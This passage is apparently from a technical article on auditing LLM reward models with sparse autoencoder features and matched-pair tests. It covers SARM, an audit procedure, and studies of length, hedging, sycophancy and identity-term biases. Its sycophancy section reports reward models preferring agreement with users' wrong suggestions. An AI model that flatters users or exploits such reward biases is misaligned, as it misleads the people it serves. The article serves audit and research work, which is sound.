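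Readers of the study raised the good objection that developers can already find out what a model rewards without an autoencoder. They look through highly rated responses, guess that the model rewards thank-yous, add some, and see the reward go up. The study didn't compare the two approaches. One of the researchers answered that features show what an edit changes by accident. For example, deleting a sentence to shorten a response also deletes its full stop, which the model may reward. That seems to me a better reason to use features in an audit than finding hypotheses, which developers can do in other ways.

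The tests may also overstate how crude the model was. As far as the researcher knew, no assistant in the training data said "Thank you. No problem!", so the model may have scored ordinary responses more sensibly.

### A reward model made of features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, changed the model so that its reward is a sum of features by design. Their model, SARM, starts from a language model such as Llama 3 8B. They train a TopK autoencoder on the stream halfway through the network, using only the last token of each sentence, because they want features of whole sentences instead of single words. They then discard the upper half of the network and the decoder, and attach a linear head to the encoder's activations:

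$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i w_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the last token of the response, and $w_i$ is its learned weight. The dictionary is 16 times as large as the stream, so a stream of 4,096 entries has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active. Training on preference pairs changes the head and the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stays frozen.

The shares $z_i w_i$ add up to the reward exactly, with no error term, because the head doesn't receive the original vector and so can't use anything the encoder drops. There are also no later layers whose effects the shares would omit. However, the sum explains only SARM and can't explain other reward models that have already been trained.

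On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark Nadaf used, the largest version scored slightly higher than Skywork's model and the smaller versions scored lower.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from Llama 3 8B | 4.2 | 73.6 |
| The same, with an autoencoder trained on all tokens | 4.2 | 71.5 |
| The same, with a random encoder at the start of training | 4.2 | 68.4 |
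| SARM, two versions from a 3-billion-parameter model | 2.4 and 1.5 | 64.2 and 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 7.5 | 66.5 |

The table doesn't include the same half-depth network with an ordinary linear head, which would be the fairest comparison. The smaller versions scored below every other model that Zhang and colleagues list, so it would be premature to say that interpretability doesn't lower scores. By 2026, a newer Skywork release, which is an ordinary reward model, led the benchmark.

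The evidence that the features are interpretable is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe features from the texts that activated them. It described one feature with a positive weight as ethical considerations, and one with a negative weight as harmful actions and advice. But the "ethical" feature was also active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", and a feature described as derogatory and offensive was active on a mild joke about three men in a bar. An auditor who relied on the descriptions could easily misjudge what the model penalises.

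They also tested one feature by changing its weight. They chose the feature whose activation differed most between the better and worse responses to safety prompts, using a selection method from *SAFER* (2025), which looks for safety-related features in ordinary reward models. Multiplying the feature's weight by a constant raised rewards on safety data and barely changed them on other data. If the weight $w_i$ is positive and the constant $c$ is greater than 1, the rise follows from the formula, because the reward of every response grows by $(c - 1) w_i z_i$, whatever the response is about. The small change on other data is more informative because it indicates that the feature is rarely or weakly active there. Neither result shows that the feature responds to safety rather than to something that often accompanies it, such as the wording of a refusal.

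Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activations during high-reward and low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. Some features separated the two groups well and could have been mistaken for a measure of good reasoning. But 99 per cent of the high-reward attempts ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the low-reward attempts. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section were enough to tell the groups apart fairly well, so the features mostly reflected whether the solution was finished.

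### From a finding to an audit result

An auditor has to change both the text and the network to find out whether a feature or layer reflects a bias. The procedure has five steps.

1. State the suspected bias so that it could turn out to be false. "Feature 412 is about confidence" is too vague. "Given two equally correct answers, the model gives the more confident one a higher reward" can fail.
2. Build response pairs that differ only in that attribute. Rewriting usually changes other things too, such as typos. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mentions a remedy from earlier work, the double rewrite. A language model changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the auditor compares the two rewritten versions, which should share the same side effects.
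3. Measure the gap in reward on these pairs in the unaltered model. If there is no gap, a large feature share isn't evidence of this bias.
4. Remove the feature, or replace the layer's output, and run the rest of the network again. If the gap was $G$ and is now $G'$, the intervention removed a share of $1 - G'/G$. Removing a random feature of similar size should do much less.
5. Check pairs that have nothing to do with the bias, to see what else the intervention changed.

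Sun and colleagues applied most of this procedure to formatting. They had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text, and strip the markup without changing the words. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown versions and set the top ten to zero. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has more elaborate formatting.

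The method replaces the whole stream with the edited reconstruction, so it also discards the reconstruction error, and discarding that error can by itself shift the reward by about a point. Subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original stream would remove the feature and leave the error in place.

Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, although the largest contributions in Nadaf's study came from layers 29 to 31. Both findings can be true because early layers can detect markup that late layers turn into reward. An auditor who searched only the layers with the largest contributions would probably have missed these features.

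### Tests for bias in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* used matched responses to test four recent reward models and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, the researchers produced a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the wordy ones 477. A model without length bias should score each kind of correct answer above the wrong answer equally often.

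| Reward model | Concise answer preferred, before and after correction | Wordy answer preferred, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

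The old model rewarded length and otherwise did no better than chance. The recent models penalised length, as Skywork's older model did in Nadaf's three pairs, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the familiar bias towards longer responses. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to give longer responses higher rewards, but those responses may also have been better, so one could wrongly conclude from the correlation alone that the recent models reward length.

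The correction removes a single direction, $p$, which the researchers compute from the final hidden states of wordy and concise answers in the same way as Nadaf's concept directions. They then remove the part of each hidden state that lies along $p$. If $h$ is the vector the linear head reads, after the final normalisation, the new score is

$$w \cdot \big(h - (p \cdot h)\,p\big) + b = w \cdot h + b - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

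The amount subtracted is a feature share, with activation $p \cdot h$ and reward alignment $w \cdot p$. The direction $p$ comes from the matched responses rather than an autoencoder. Because the removal happens right before the head, it is equivalent to replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot p)\,p$ for every response.

The correction removed about three quarters of the gap between concise and wordy answers in the AllenAI model, from 25.0 to 6.4 points, and about a quarter in the Llama-based Skywork model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers count this as no worse than the original, but they allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is generous.

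They also tested hedging, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. This made the models prefer a correct answer to a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After a similar correction, the drop was at most 1.8 points in any model.

But the correction also made the models less likely to rank a plain correct answer above a hedged one, which by the researchers' standard a model should do when it can solve the problem. On mathematics questions that the four recent models ranked correctly, they put the plain answer first at least 99.9 per cent of the time before the correction, and only 60 to 74 per cent of the time after it.

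The method did not work for sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggestion to each question. On questions that a model got right without a suggestion, it preferred agreeing with a wrong one 24 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced this in some cases, but also reduced agreement with users who were right. For the larger Qwen-based model on one set of tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent, and agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model otherwise got wrong, fell from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent.

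The formula helps explain the failure. Changing $w$ in the same way for every response can remove a bonus for agreeing, but it can't make that bonus depend on whether the user is right.

Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress one attribute, training pressure can shift to correlated attributes. An auditor who has corrected a length bias should therefore measure confidence, formatting and agreement again. *One Bias After Another* mostly uses tasks with checkable answers and doesn't examine how far the biases carry over to a policy trained on these rewards.

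### Scoring every one-word answer

Some biases can be detected without looking inside the network. Christian and colleagues asked ten reward models, including both of Nadaf's, to rate every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Llama 3 model rated about 128,000 answers and a Gemma model about 256,000. Every answer is one token long, so length and layout can't explain differences in the scores.

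Models from the same developer gave surprisingly different rankings. One put variants of "love" and "wonder" near the top, and violent words and slurs at the bottom. Another ranked "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but also to "homosexuals".

Changing the question helps interpret such results. If a model had learned to treat a group's name as a bad thing, the name should score well as an answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" For one model, a search over answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both questions. This suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms appear too often in the rejected responses of training data meant to make models harmless.

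They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where over 12,000 visitors had ranked about 7,500 people, things and concepts. The visitors placed "Black people" around 200th, while the models placed it around 6,600th on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and a reward model seldom has to rate a one-word answer. To find out whether the penalty matters in practice, an auditor would need matched pairs of full responses that differ only in the group they mention.
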